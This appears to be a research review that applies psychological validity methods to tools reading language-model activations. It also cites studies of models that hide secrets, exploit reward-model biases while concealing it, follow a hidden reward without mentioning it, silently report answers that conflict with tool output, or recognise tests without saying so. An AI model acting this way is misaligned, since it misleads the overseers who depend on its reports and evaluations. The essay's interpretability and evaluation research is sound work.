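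Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as an attribute that people are supposed to have and that their test performance is assumed to reflect. In their invented example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Using the scores to predict sweating requires no interpretation of the correlation, but claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety does, because it might instead measure academic ambition. The scores also correlate 0.45 with how tense other students think the person is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but have almost no correlation with career aims or social class. We would expect this pattern if the test measured proneness to anxiety, but not if it measured ambition.

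Cronbach and Meehl call the set of expected relations a nomological network. The network has to connect the construct to things people can observe, and whoever proposes the test has to state the network clearly enough for others to reject it. The proposer cannot defend a claim against repeated negative results by reinterpreting the construct each time. This standard would rule out the clinicians' habit, described earlier, of taking violent stories as a sign of aggression in both aggressive and meek people.

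They also wanted researchers to estimate how much of a score the construct explains. Suppose a psychologist defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring gives 0.16, so at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires creativity, squaring gives a tentative lower limit of 36 per cent for the share that creativity explains. That share is then between 36 and 84 per cent. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed this advice.

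Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this reasoning into a procedure. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same thing. Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement between measures of different things, so a test can fail by correlating too highly with a measure of something else. One of their examples is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, while each correlated 0.31 to 0.48 with a subtest of general mental alertness that used a similar task. The scores depended at least as much on the type of task as on any separate social ability.

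The same comparison works for a verbalizer. In an invented example, a researcher scores 200 transcripts for two states, the model's belief that it is being tested and its suspicion that the user is lying. She scores each state once from a verbalizer's descriptions and once with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. The two belief scores correlate at 0.45. But the verbalizer's belief score correlates at 0.70 with its own suspicion score and at 0.40 with the probe's suspicion score, so the verbalizer may just be writing in a suspicious tone about certain transcripts. If the last two correlations were 0.15 and 0.10, the 0.45 would be much better evidence that the verbalizer's descriptions track the belief.

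Convergence also counts for more when the methods have little in common. Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as reliability and agreement between very different ones as validity, so two verbalizers trained on the same data add less than a verbalizer and a method that doesn't use language. In a case reported by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, likewise showed "ends in 91" features on the original problem outweighing the tool's result. This agreement supports the claim that the model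 used the answer it had already worked out. It doesn't support the descriptions' references to deception, which appeared only where the model was already writing the false report. The researchers interpreted those references as the model registering the mismatch, not planning to deceive.

### Where known states come from

A researcher can test the verbalizer on states she knows something about before interpreting its descriptions of states nobody can verify. What she learns from the test depends on how she knows about those states.

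| Source of the known state | What a correct description can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A fact in the prompt | Information about the input survived to that layer | Whether the model added to it or used it |
| An injected concept | The verbalizer can put that concept into words at that strength | Whether it can read fainter states that arise in ordinary use |
| A secret learned in training | The verbalizer can find something that is absent from the text | Whether it can find a state that changes from case to case |
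| A change in behaviour when a cue is removed | The description tracks what influenced the answer | How the activation represents that influence |

Facts in a prompt are the easiest test material to obtain and the least informative. Li and colleagues argue that tests using them can show only whether processing has removed information about the input, not whether the target model has added knowledge of its own.

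Injected concepts do not always have the intended effect. Bazzani and Mossing made vectors for 58 concepts and excluded the one for xylophones because it did not make the model talk about xylophones. In their standard test, the injected vector was as long as the median activation at that layer, and an ordinary thought may not be that prominent. They also injected at layer 12 and found that a verbalizer trained on layer 24 named the concept more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18. So if a verbalizer fails to name a concept from one layer's activations, the concept may still be present in the model.

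Models trained to hide something avoid the worst problem with facts in a prompt, since the answer does not appear in the text. Karvonen and colleagues released secret-word models built on Qwen3-8B, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adds forty more, built on two models with 27 billion parameters. But these models may be too easy a test. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, cite work suggesting that this sort of training adds a strong, fairly constant vector to a model's activations. A secret-word model would then resemble a model with a concept already injected, which oracles are good at detecting. When Jakkli and colleagues added a weak pirate vector to a model, the oracle reported that the model was "contemplating the mysteries of the sea", even though the model's reply about its day looked almost unchanged and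 a language model given only that reply did not detect anything unusual.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report a result that fits this explanation. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of its secret-keeping version and had a verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. But the added vector may not be equally readable at every position. Bazzani and Mossing's verbalizer mentioned the secret far more often at the start of the model's reply than elsewhere.

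The verbalizer may also have learned the secret in its own training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested theirs on a model trained on invented documents about 52 biases in the systems that score models' answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent that could read descriptions of the model's activations could discover the cause of this behavior without access to the training data. However, the verbalizer had started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already held implicit knowledge of the invented documents. The audit shows that the verbalizer is useful for finding a hidden objective, but some of the correct details may have come from its weights rather than from the activation.

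Researchers can also induce a known behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a set of 62 clerical tasks that it could not complete, such as looking up an unavailable record, and kept the cases in which it reliably invented an answer without admitting it. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". Their judge flagged only about 1 per cent of transcripts without an invention, which is good discriminant evidence. Researchers still have to infer that the model represented the answer as made up, because they know only that it made the answer up.

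### Identical tokens with different states

Jakkli and colleagues designed a test in which text close to the activation could not give the answer away. They used activation oracles for Qwen3-32B and 25 pairs of puzzles. One puzzle in each pair was complete, for example one that gave a swimming pool's length and width. The other withheld something the model needed, for example by giving only the pool's floor area. As the model reasoned about these puzzles, it produced stretches of text such as "No, because it's a" that contained no hint about which version it had received. The researchers selected 54 of these segments and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. They compared three conditions:

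| Puzzle | Words at the tested position | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the run on the complete puzzle | 57% |

The bottom row removes most of the support the top two rows give for thinking that the oracle could detect missing information, even imperfectly. The model had the incomplete puzzle, as in the middle row, but the oracle received activations over exactly the same words as in the top row. The oracle's answers went back to the level for complete puzzles. In 53 of 54 pairs with matching words, it gave the same answer for both states.

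The remaining pair of percentages does not support the oracle. They correspond to 32 and 31 cases out of 54, so the one answer that changed must have been "missing" for the complete puzzle and "not missing" for the incomplete one. The oracle also never identified the missing item correctly, and it confabulated every item it said was missing from a complete puzzle.

This is strong evidence against using that oracle with that question to detect missing information, but weaker evidence about why the oracle failed. The activations in the two matched conditions came from different contexts, but Jakkli and colleagues did not show that the activations encoded the missing item at those words. The model may not have been representing the gap while it wrote "No, because it's a", especially when the researchers had chosen the words for it. A probe trained on the same activations would have helped, because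 if it could tell complete from incomplete puzzles on new examples, the information was there and the oracle missed it.

Yes-or-no answers can also hide a difference that shows in the probabilities. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that some oracles answered "No" almost regardless of the question. On a test for sycophancy (adapting answers to please the user), one oracle was right 50 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance. But when they compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", its AUC was 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. The 53 matching answers might likewise hide small changes in probability, but such changes would not explain the failure to name what was missing.

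Bauer and colleagues included a version of this test in a benchmark for oracles. Their version gives the oracle activations over the same words from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. Their improved oracles did substantially better on it. A verbalizer that passes has used more than the words at the tested position, but it may still have used earlier text, which attention carries into the activation.

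Jakkli and colleagues observed this in another experiment. They started with cases in which an oracle had correctly explained why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning, then edited the reasoning to contain a different mistake while keeping the tested words the same. In 15 edited cases, the oracle gave the new reason correctly 8 times, kept its old answer 5 times and gave a wrong new answer twice. All 8 correct answers repeated a keyword from just before the tested words. For example, when the edited reasoning checked only the last digit of a product, the oracle described uncertainty "beyond the last digit". To support a claim about the model's state, a test must use cases where neither the tested words nor the earlier text reveals the answer.

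### Evaluation awareness, where nobody knows the answer

Developers test models for dangerous behaviour before release, and the results may mislead them if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently. Some models write that they suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests without writing that it had. They counted the model as aware in a transcript if a description from any of 50 sampled positions referred to being tested. They could not compare this measure with the model's actual belief, so they changed conditions that should affect the belief and checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction.

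The first comparison was between transcripts from 16 evaluations and transcripts of ordinary use. Descriptions indicated that the model suspected a test in 2 of 50 transcripts from internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was also low on ordinary traffic that Anthropic had flagged as harmful, which is a harder comparison because such traffic can resemble a safety test. Cronbach and Meehl recommend comparing groups in this way and expect the groups to overlap. Perfect separation would be suspicious, since a model may not recognize every test.

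Next, the researchers added or subtracted a vector made from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt that did not. On all six evaluations, the descriptions showed awareness of being tested more often when the vector was added to the model's activations and less often when it was subtracted. In a separate set of nine safety evaluations, six showed almost no awareness to begin with. In the other three, stronger subtraction steadily reduced both the awareness in the descriptions and the suspicions the model wrote down.

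Finally, another Claude model rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For instance, a formal chemistry question with four options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

These results give the measure a small nomological network, and all three manipulations agree with it, but the evidence is mostly convergent. Šekrst and Geld object that the manipulations would have the same effect on a state that represented an artificial prompt or the format of a benchmark. The realism edits are especially open to this objection, since they change the format in order to change the belief. Adding the testing vector puts information about testing into the activations that the verbalizer reads,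 so its descriptions would probably refer to testing more often even if the model's belief did not change. Subtracting the vector gives better evidence, because the resulting fall in written suspicions is a change in the model's own behaviour.

The two flagged Claude Code transcripts illustrate the same difficulty. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. The descriptions reflected that topic, which is different from the model believing it was being evaluated.

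Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure and the model's belief move in the same direction. They say the measure is not calibrated, so a rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time. In an evaluation where the model has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model's own writing did. The researchers had sampled only a few positions from long replies, but even at positions next to a written suspicion, the descriptions didn't mention it. They recommend the measure for comparing evaluations or conditions and advise against using it to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

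Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to supply the missing answer for each case. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put § in its reply whenever it believed it was being evaluated, without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. Unlike a secret word, the state that § marks can change from one prompt to the next. The sign appeared on 99.7 per cent of questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark, but on 0.1 per cent when a system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation. The questions and their format were the same, so this comparison separates recognition from formatting, which the realism edits cannot do.

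They then tested whether activations recorded before the sign could predict it. The best activation-oracle readout had a median AUC of 0.632 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.661 for the best probe and 0.717 for the best version of a method that translates activations into likely words. None was reliable on all four. On one benchmark, a high score could reflect just the prompt's first word, because whether it was "Answer" or "Make" predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

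Donnelly and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, so their results do not contradict those for Opus 4.6. The sign is also a trained behaviour standing in for a belief. But the model mostly reacted to conspicuous features of exam questions, so its recognition should have been easier to detect than a subtler suspicion. The weak results are a reason to be careful with an oracle's answer about any one transcript.

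### Editing a description and watching the model

An autoencoder's reconstructor turns text back into activations, so a researcher can change a description and test the consequences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned the rhyme. The researchers edited this description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor R converted both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference to the model's real activation h at the line break:

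Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The strength α sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation h, so at 0.5 the vector is half as long as h. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The procedure worked about half the time. Some of the failures were odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

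The result shows that a direction derived from the descriptions can change the rhyme from the line break onwards. It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate. Given the two descriptions, Δ depends only on them and the reconstructor, so a vector that pushes the model towards "mouse" could work even if the activation had held no plan to write "rabbit". The disappearance of "rabbit" is more relevant, but a strong push towards another word could cause that too.

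The researchers also tried replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description, but Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The researchers suggest that in Opus the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may not be preserved well enough by the reconstruction. The failure therefore doesn't refute the description, but it limits the support that the successful runs provide.

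In a second experiment, the edit did not name the desired output. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed the references to reward in these descriptions into references to penalty, made a steering vector as before, and added it at a single character, the bracket that closed the line of code. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and it still always answered with a number. This comparison makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of the same size would have had this effect.

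Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model had a belief about the reward before it chose a number, and that the description captured this belief. Šekrst and Geld think the result allows a weaker reading, in which the model may respond to the edit as it would to a new instruction saying that even numbers will be penalized. On that reading, the experiment shows that the altered state influences the choice, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

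The behaviour also varied with the size of the reward in the code and with details of how the model generated its answer, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. A useful next test would be to add the same vector to a prompt that asks for a number but offers no reward. If the model still gave more odd numbers, the vector would probably just be pushing it towards odd outputs. If the effect appeared only when the prompt contained a reward, the researchers could ask the steered model which numbers earned it. A changed belief about the reward should change that answer too.

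## Record what the model says when nothing, or something else, was injected

When a description of an activation mentions deception, a reader needs to know how often the verbalizer mentions deception when nothing, or something unrelated, was injected. Psychologists address the same problem in their tests with norms, the distribution of responses in an ordinary comparison group. In 1999, psychologists learned that the norms for Exner's Rorschach system were badly off, and that clinicians who used them had been comparing their patients with a standard that most healthy people fail to meet.

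### Healthy people who looked disturbed

In a reflection response, someone sees one part of a blot as the mirror image of another. Exner treated this as a sign of narcissism, and in his norms only 7 per cent of adults gave one. *Current nonpatient data for the Rorschach, WAIS-R, and MMPI-2* (Shaffer, 1999) reports that, of 123 non-patient adults in central California, 29 per cent gave at least one reflection response and about one in six scored in the pathological range on the Schizophrenia Index. Lilienfeld and colleagues add that 32 other studies of non-patients, taken together, gave similar results.

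The discrepancy was especially large for a score called X+%, the share of a person's answers that fit the blot in a conventional way. Exner's norms had a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores spread) of 0.08. The Californians averaged 0.51, so a typical healthy adult appeared to have a severe problem with perception:

(0.51 − 0.79) / 0.08 = −3.5 standard deviations

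One critic objected that graduate students had tested the Californians. But Meyer, Erdberg and Shaffer (2007), in *Toward International Normative Reference Data for the Comprehensive System*, later combined 4,704 records from 17 countries, with very different examiners and languages, and got a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.13. Against these norms the same score is unremarkable:

(0.51 − 0.52) / 0.13 = −0.08 standard deviations

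A quarter of the adults in the international norms gave a reflection response.

Bad norms also led to unsupported research findings. *Coming to Grips With Negative Evidence for the Comprehensive System* (Wood, Lilienfeld and colleagues, 2001) discusses a book that compared prisoners who had antisocial personality disorder to Exner's norms and concluded that they were narcissistic and anxious and had disordered thinking. Ordinary Americans differ from those norms in the same directions, so the comparison gave no reason to think the prisoners were unusual.

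Meyer's *Evidence to Correct Misperceptions About Rorschach Norms* offered more benign explanations. The rules for judging how well an answer fits the blot had changed substantially over the years, and Exner had chosen non-patients who functioned well socially or at work. Both explanations are reasonable, but both describe ways norms go wrong. A comparison group has to resemble the people an examiner will test, and examiners have to score both groups by the same rules. Adult norms may not suit children, whose scores varied so much between samples that Meyer and colleagues advised against using many of those scores to infer psychopathology.

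### Norms for a verbalizer

Norms for a verbalizer are much cheaper to collect. The researcher keeps the prompt, the question, the layer, the token position and the scoring rules fixed and varies only what she injects. These four controls are the most useful:

| Control | What the answers show | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | What the prompt and question elicit by themselves | An injection may change the answers whatever it contains |
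| Random vector of equal length | The effect of disturbing the computation at all | Random vectors are unlike anything the model computes |
| Average activation | What the verbalizer writes about activations from that layer and position in general | An average has no particular content for the verbalizer to elaborate on |
| Activation from another text | What it writes about a real state other than the one in question | The other text may have produced the same state |

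In an invented example, a verbalizer describes an activation from one transcript as showing that "the model is concealing something". The researcher runs each of four controls 300 times and counts the descriptions that mention concealment. She finds none with no injection, 3 with random vectors, 18 with average activations and 93 with activations from unrelated transcripts. The description would look unusual if she had run only the first three controls, but the last shows that this verbalizer mentions concealment for 31 per cent of unrelated transcripts. If the last count had also been 3, the description would deserve attention, and she could calculate how much it should change her belief.

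The control without an injection matters most when a model reports on itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that the base version of Gemma3-27B, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, claimed to detect an injected thought in about 40 per cent of trials with an injection. It made the same claim in 42.3 per cent of trials without one, so the first figure is not evidence of detection. After the usual further training, the model gave no false alarms with the standard prompt.

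The false alarm rate also depends on the wording of the question. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, it said yes 20 per cent of the time with no injection and 42 per cent of the time with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested any awareness of the injected concept. A researcher who rewords the question therefore needs to collect new norms.

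Random vectors test whether any disturbance of the same size would have produced the same answer. In Lindsey's experiment, random vectors had no effect until he made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength he had used for "dust". Even then, the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials, and the words it claimed to notice showed no pattern. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the results with concept vectors. But a random direction probably has little to do with the directions a model uses to represent anything, so this control is easy to pass, and injecting the vector for a different concept is a harder test.

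Averaging many activations from the same layer and position keeps what they have in common, such as the fact that a reply is about to begin, and cancels out most of the rest. It also shortens the vector, so the researcher should rescale it to a typical length unless the method already does so.

For a trained verbalizer, activations from other texts are the most informative control, because the verbalizer learned to describe real activations and may behave oddly with anything else. The other texts should resemble the one being studied in topic and format. In the puzzle experiment by Jakkli and colleagues, the complete puzzles were the control, and the oracle reported missing information for more than half of them. A comparison with news articles or recipes might have hidden these false reports.

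### How many control runs are enough

A control that produces no false alarms doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If n independent runs produce none, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result (at the usual 95 per cent level) is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 30 clean runs, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. After 50 it could be 5.8 per cent, and after 100, 3 per cent. To rule out a rate above 1 per cent, a researcher needs 299 clean runs. This matters most for rare states, where a false-alarm rate of a few per cent can produce more false reports than true ones.

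When the control rate p is not close to zero, the margin of error is about

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 30 per cent of control descriptions mention concealment, the margin of error is 9 percentage points with 100 runs and 4.5 with 400, because halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

These figures assume that each run adds new information. If the model always picks the most probable next token, a hundred runs without an injection will all produce the same reply, so the researcher has to sample the replies with some randomness or vary the prompt's wording slightly. For the other controls, she should use a new random vector or a new text in each run, because a hundred descriptions of one unrelated text would mostly reflect that text. If she chose the layer and strength because they gave the best results, she needs new trials to measure how well they work.

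### Noticing and naming in two large models

Lederman and Mahowald ran the largest replication of Lindsey's experiment described here. They tested two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, on 821 concepts: Lindsey's 50 plus 771 other nouns. They injected every concept at several layers and strengths, running 61,575 trials with Qwen and 26,272 with Llama. They reused Lindsey's question, graded replies with a language model as he did, told the models to expect an injection on half of the trials, and excluded incoherent replies from the rates.

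| Model and measure | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, noticed an injection | 3.6% (layer 80) | 53.9% (layer 30) |
| Qwen, named the concept | 1.3% (layer 80) | 13.9% (layer 70) |
| Llama, noticed an injection | 4.3% (layer 70) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Llama, named the concept | 0.7% (layer 80) | 12.9% (layer 30) |

When nothing was injected, Qwen never claimed to notice an injection in 30 runs, and Llama never did in 50. These controls are easily enough to distinguish the rates of noticing at layer 30 from false alarms, but not the lowest rates. Qwen's false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, which is above its lowest rate of noticing, 3.6 per cent. Llama's could be as high as 5.8 per cent, and its lowest rate of noticing is 4.3 per cent.

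Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model named the right concept, so his success rate of about 20 per cent should be compared with the rates for naming. That rate also comes from his best settings, while Lederman and Mahowald averaged over injection strengths. His control was stronger, with no false alarms in 100 trials for Anthropic's released Claude models. Some unreleased variants, trained to refuse fewer requests, gave many false alarms, and one of them most often claimed to detect "apple" and "elephant".

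### What a model says when it is guessing

Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers (74.8 per cent) were "apple". "Dog" came second with 6 per cent. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3 per cent. In a large collection of film and television subtitles, "apple" makes up 0.003 per cent of the words. Even when "apple" is excluded, the models' wrong answers tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

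This would have been hard to predict by asking the models for words. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97 per cent when told "Name a word", but only 2.4 per cent when told "Pick a random word". Llama gives "apple" only 0.01 per cent for "Name a word" and is more likely to say "Cloud". When Lederman and Mahowald used the real experimental prompt with no injection, Qwen's probability for "apple" never rose above 0.014 per cent at any layer. A researcher who relied on that control would have concluded that "apple" was a very surprising answer. She has to inject other concepts and see what the model calls them to find out which names are uninformative.

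Trained verbalizers can also default to certain answers. One activation oracle answered "10" or "12" to every sum. On sums of two digits from 1 to 9, an oracle that always said "10" would be right 11 per cent of the time without reading anything from the activation, because nine of the 81 possible pairs add up to 10. Any one of its correct answers might look impressive, but its answers to a few other sums would show that it always says "10". Vague descriptions have a similar advantage because they fit many states.

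Lederman and Mahowald argue from models' wrong answers that models detect an injection without access to its content. If a model had partial access, they reason, its wrong guesses should resemble the injected concept. But they told the grader to accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood, such as "cold" for "snow", so near misses that would have counted against their view were marked correct. This weakens their argument, though it does not explain why three quarters of the wrong answers were the same word.

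### Whether an injection makes a model say yes

A model may also claim to notice an injection because the injection makes it more likely to say yes to any question. Runs without an injection can't reveal this bias, since the injection causes it. To detect it, the researcher has to inject the vector and ask an unrelated yes-or-no question.

Lindsey injected concepts while asking the model unrelated questions that it normally answers no to, and found no increase in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the test with 20 questions and got nearly the same result. Excluding questions that already got a yes without an injection, each model said yes in fewer than 3 per cent of trials on all but one question. Llama said yes in 11.2 per cent of trials when asked whether snakes have eyelids, and Qwen in 22.7 per cent when asked whether it had a special interest in fruits. Qwen's result may be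 connected with its tendency to say "apple".

Questions about snakes have little in common with the experiment, so Lederman and Mahowald also wrote controls that kept its wording. One prompt told Qwen that Donald Trump would inject thoughts into a cow's mind on half of the trials, then asked whether he was doing so. With no injection, Qwen always said no. With a strong injection at layer 30, it said yes in 16.3 per cent of coherent replies. When a similar prompt offered it the sensation of having hands, it claimed to feel them in 29 per cent. Asking only about snakes and spiders would therefore have badly underestimated Qwen's bias towards saying yes. At the same layer and strength, Qwen claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it said yes to either control, so this bias probably doesn't account for all of its success.

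In another control, the model read a transcript in which a researcher asked a different model about injected thoughts, then judged whether that other model had received one. The transcript contained no evidence either way. At many layers, the injected model answered yes about the other model roughly as often as it did about itself, so its claims about itself at those layers are poor evidence that it noticed the injection.

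At some earlier layers, the model said yes much less often about the other model. In the first version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence that models have direct access to their own states. They later found that the prompt about the other model was also longer, so they needed further controls to tell whether the subject or the length mattered. When they wrote an equally long prompt in which the model read the transcript as a conversation with itself, it also said yes much less often. With a short prompt about another model, the rate rose a great deal, though it often stayed below the rate for the original question. They now have less confidence in their original interpretation.

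The bias can be complete in a small model. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it had detected an injected thought and compared its answers with those to questions such as "Is the Moon made of green cheese?" They worked with logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, and measured how far an injection shifted the model towards "Yes":

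Δ = (logit of "Yes" − logit of "No") with injection − (logit of "Yes" − logit of "No") without injection

Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the injection question and the factual questions had a correlation of 0.999. The average difference between them was −0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero, so neither shift was consistently larger. This measure therefore gave no evidence that the model detected the injections.

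Hahami and colleagues then replaced the yes-or-no question with one that such a bias can't affect. They injected a vector into one of several sentences and asked the model which one. They put the injection in each position in turn, so a model that tended to choose the first sentence would do no better than chance. With five sentences, where guessing gives 20 per cent, Llama-8B was right about 88 per cent of the time at its best layer and strength. Small models therefore seem able to locate an injection even when their yes-or-no answers are worthless. But the best setting overstates how well they do in general. With ten sentences and an average over all settings, the same model was right 16.8 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 10.

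### Whether noticing depends on the content

Lederman and Mahowald ran three more experiments to separate noticing from naming. In the first, they replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the name of the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." This improved naming more than noticing at every layer. For Qwen, naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points (from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent at layer 35) and noticing by up to 11.4. The word caused no false alarms when nothing was injected, so the models weren't simply treating an out-of-place word as proof of an injection.

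Next, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began its reply. Qwen detected injections about as often as before. It mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or above, but there was no significant difference from layer 20 to layer 40. At layer 50 and above, many correct names therefore seem to depend on a vector that keeps pushing the model towards the word while it writes.

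Finally, they found that "apple" and other wrong names came about 12 words into the reply, while correct names came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35. This fits a model that decides early that something is unusual and says "apple" unless the injection has time to steer it towards the right word. Lindsey's rule that the model must report the injection before it names the concept does not exclude such cases.

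*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* supports the separation with evidence from inside Gemma3-27B. It identifies a group of internal features, which it calls gates, that promote the answer "No". An injection activates other features in the layers just above it, and these suppress the gates. Restoring the gates to their normal activity during an injection reduced noticing from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. To test naming separately, the researchers started the reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model finish. Restoring the gates then reduced naming only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent, so naming must rely largely on something else.

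But the same study shows that the content of an injection affects whether the model notices it. Gemma noticed an injection of "trees" in 97 per cent of trials and never noticed "monuments". Some of the features that suppress the gates respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite. The researchers also tested whether the model notices some concepts only because their vectors point in a direction that means "yes". If a single direction were responsible, the model might notice the vector made by subtracting concept B from concept A, but it should not notice the reverse. For pairs of concepts that the model usually noticed, it noticed both versions 23.3 per cent of the time, compared with 3.2 per cent for pairs that it usually missed.

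These results can be reconciled with Lederman and Mahowald's because many content-specific features can feed into a common set of gates, just as smoke from different materials can set off the same alarm. Whether the model detects an injection then depends on the concept, but the detection signal carries little information about which concept was injected. An average detection rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate for any particular concept, and a correct "yes" is little evidence that the model goes on to name the right concept.

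In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) offer the strongest evidence that a model can retain injected content after the injection ends. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. The model could answer only from what it had stored about the earlier text. They recorded the probability of "yes" instead of sampling replies. With a plain prompt, the injection raised that probability from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent.

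Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and injections had almost none on the model's responses to factual questions with clear answers. On questions that the model often gets wrong, such as the one about snakes' eyelids, an injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, the probability shifted more on these questions than on the question about injections. The bias may therefore be strongest where the model is unsure, so researchers should include some control questions that the model finds difficult. Replacing the explanation with a poetic document raised the probability of "yes" to 47 per cent without any injection.

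To test for content, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and read its choice from its activations near the last layer. They measured success as mutual information, which is the amount by which the answer reduces uncertainty about the concept:

I = H(concept) − H(concept | answer)

Here H is uncertainty in bits, which for nine equally likely concepts is log₂ 9, or 3.17. A model that always gave the same answer, as Qwen nearly did with "apple", would score 0 even though it would sometimes be right. Under the best of 24 prompts, the model scored 1.66 bits. That left 1.51 bits of uncertainty, about as much as in a choice among three concepts, so the answers carried a good deal of information about content.

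It is less clear whether the model recognized this content as injected. Lederman and Mahowald object that the effects of an injection can persist without the model registering them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their experiment can't rule this out. The mutual information was highest under a prompt where the model did no better than chance at saying whether there had been an injection. Both teams found that the tendency to answer "yes" was stronger in the middle layers than in the final answer, so a model's denial is weak evidence that it holds no trace of the injection.

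Identification rates also varied widely among the nine concepts in the average. Under the best prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent, but never "cats" or "bread".

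## Check that the description would not fit almost any state

Control runs show how often a verbalizer writes a given phrase, but not how many states the phrase would be true of. An unusually worded description can still fit nearly any state. Psychologists faced this problem because people readily recognized themselves in descriptions that would have suited anyone.

### The Barnum effect

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer describes giving the 39 students in an introductory class a questionnaire on topics including hobbies, reading and secret ambitions, and promising each of them a personality sketch. A week later he handed out typed sketches with the students' names on them. Every sketch consisted of the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book.

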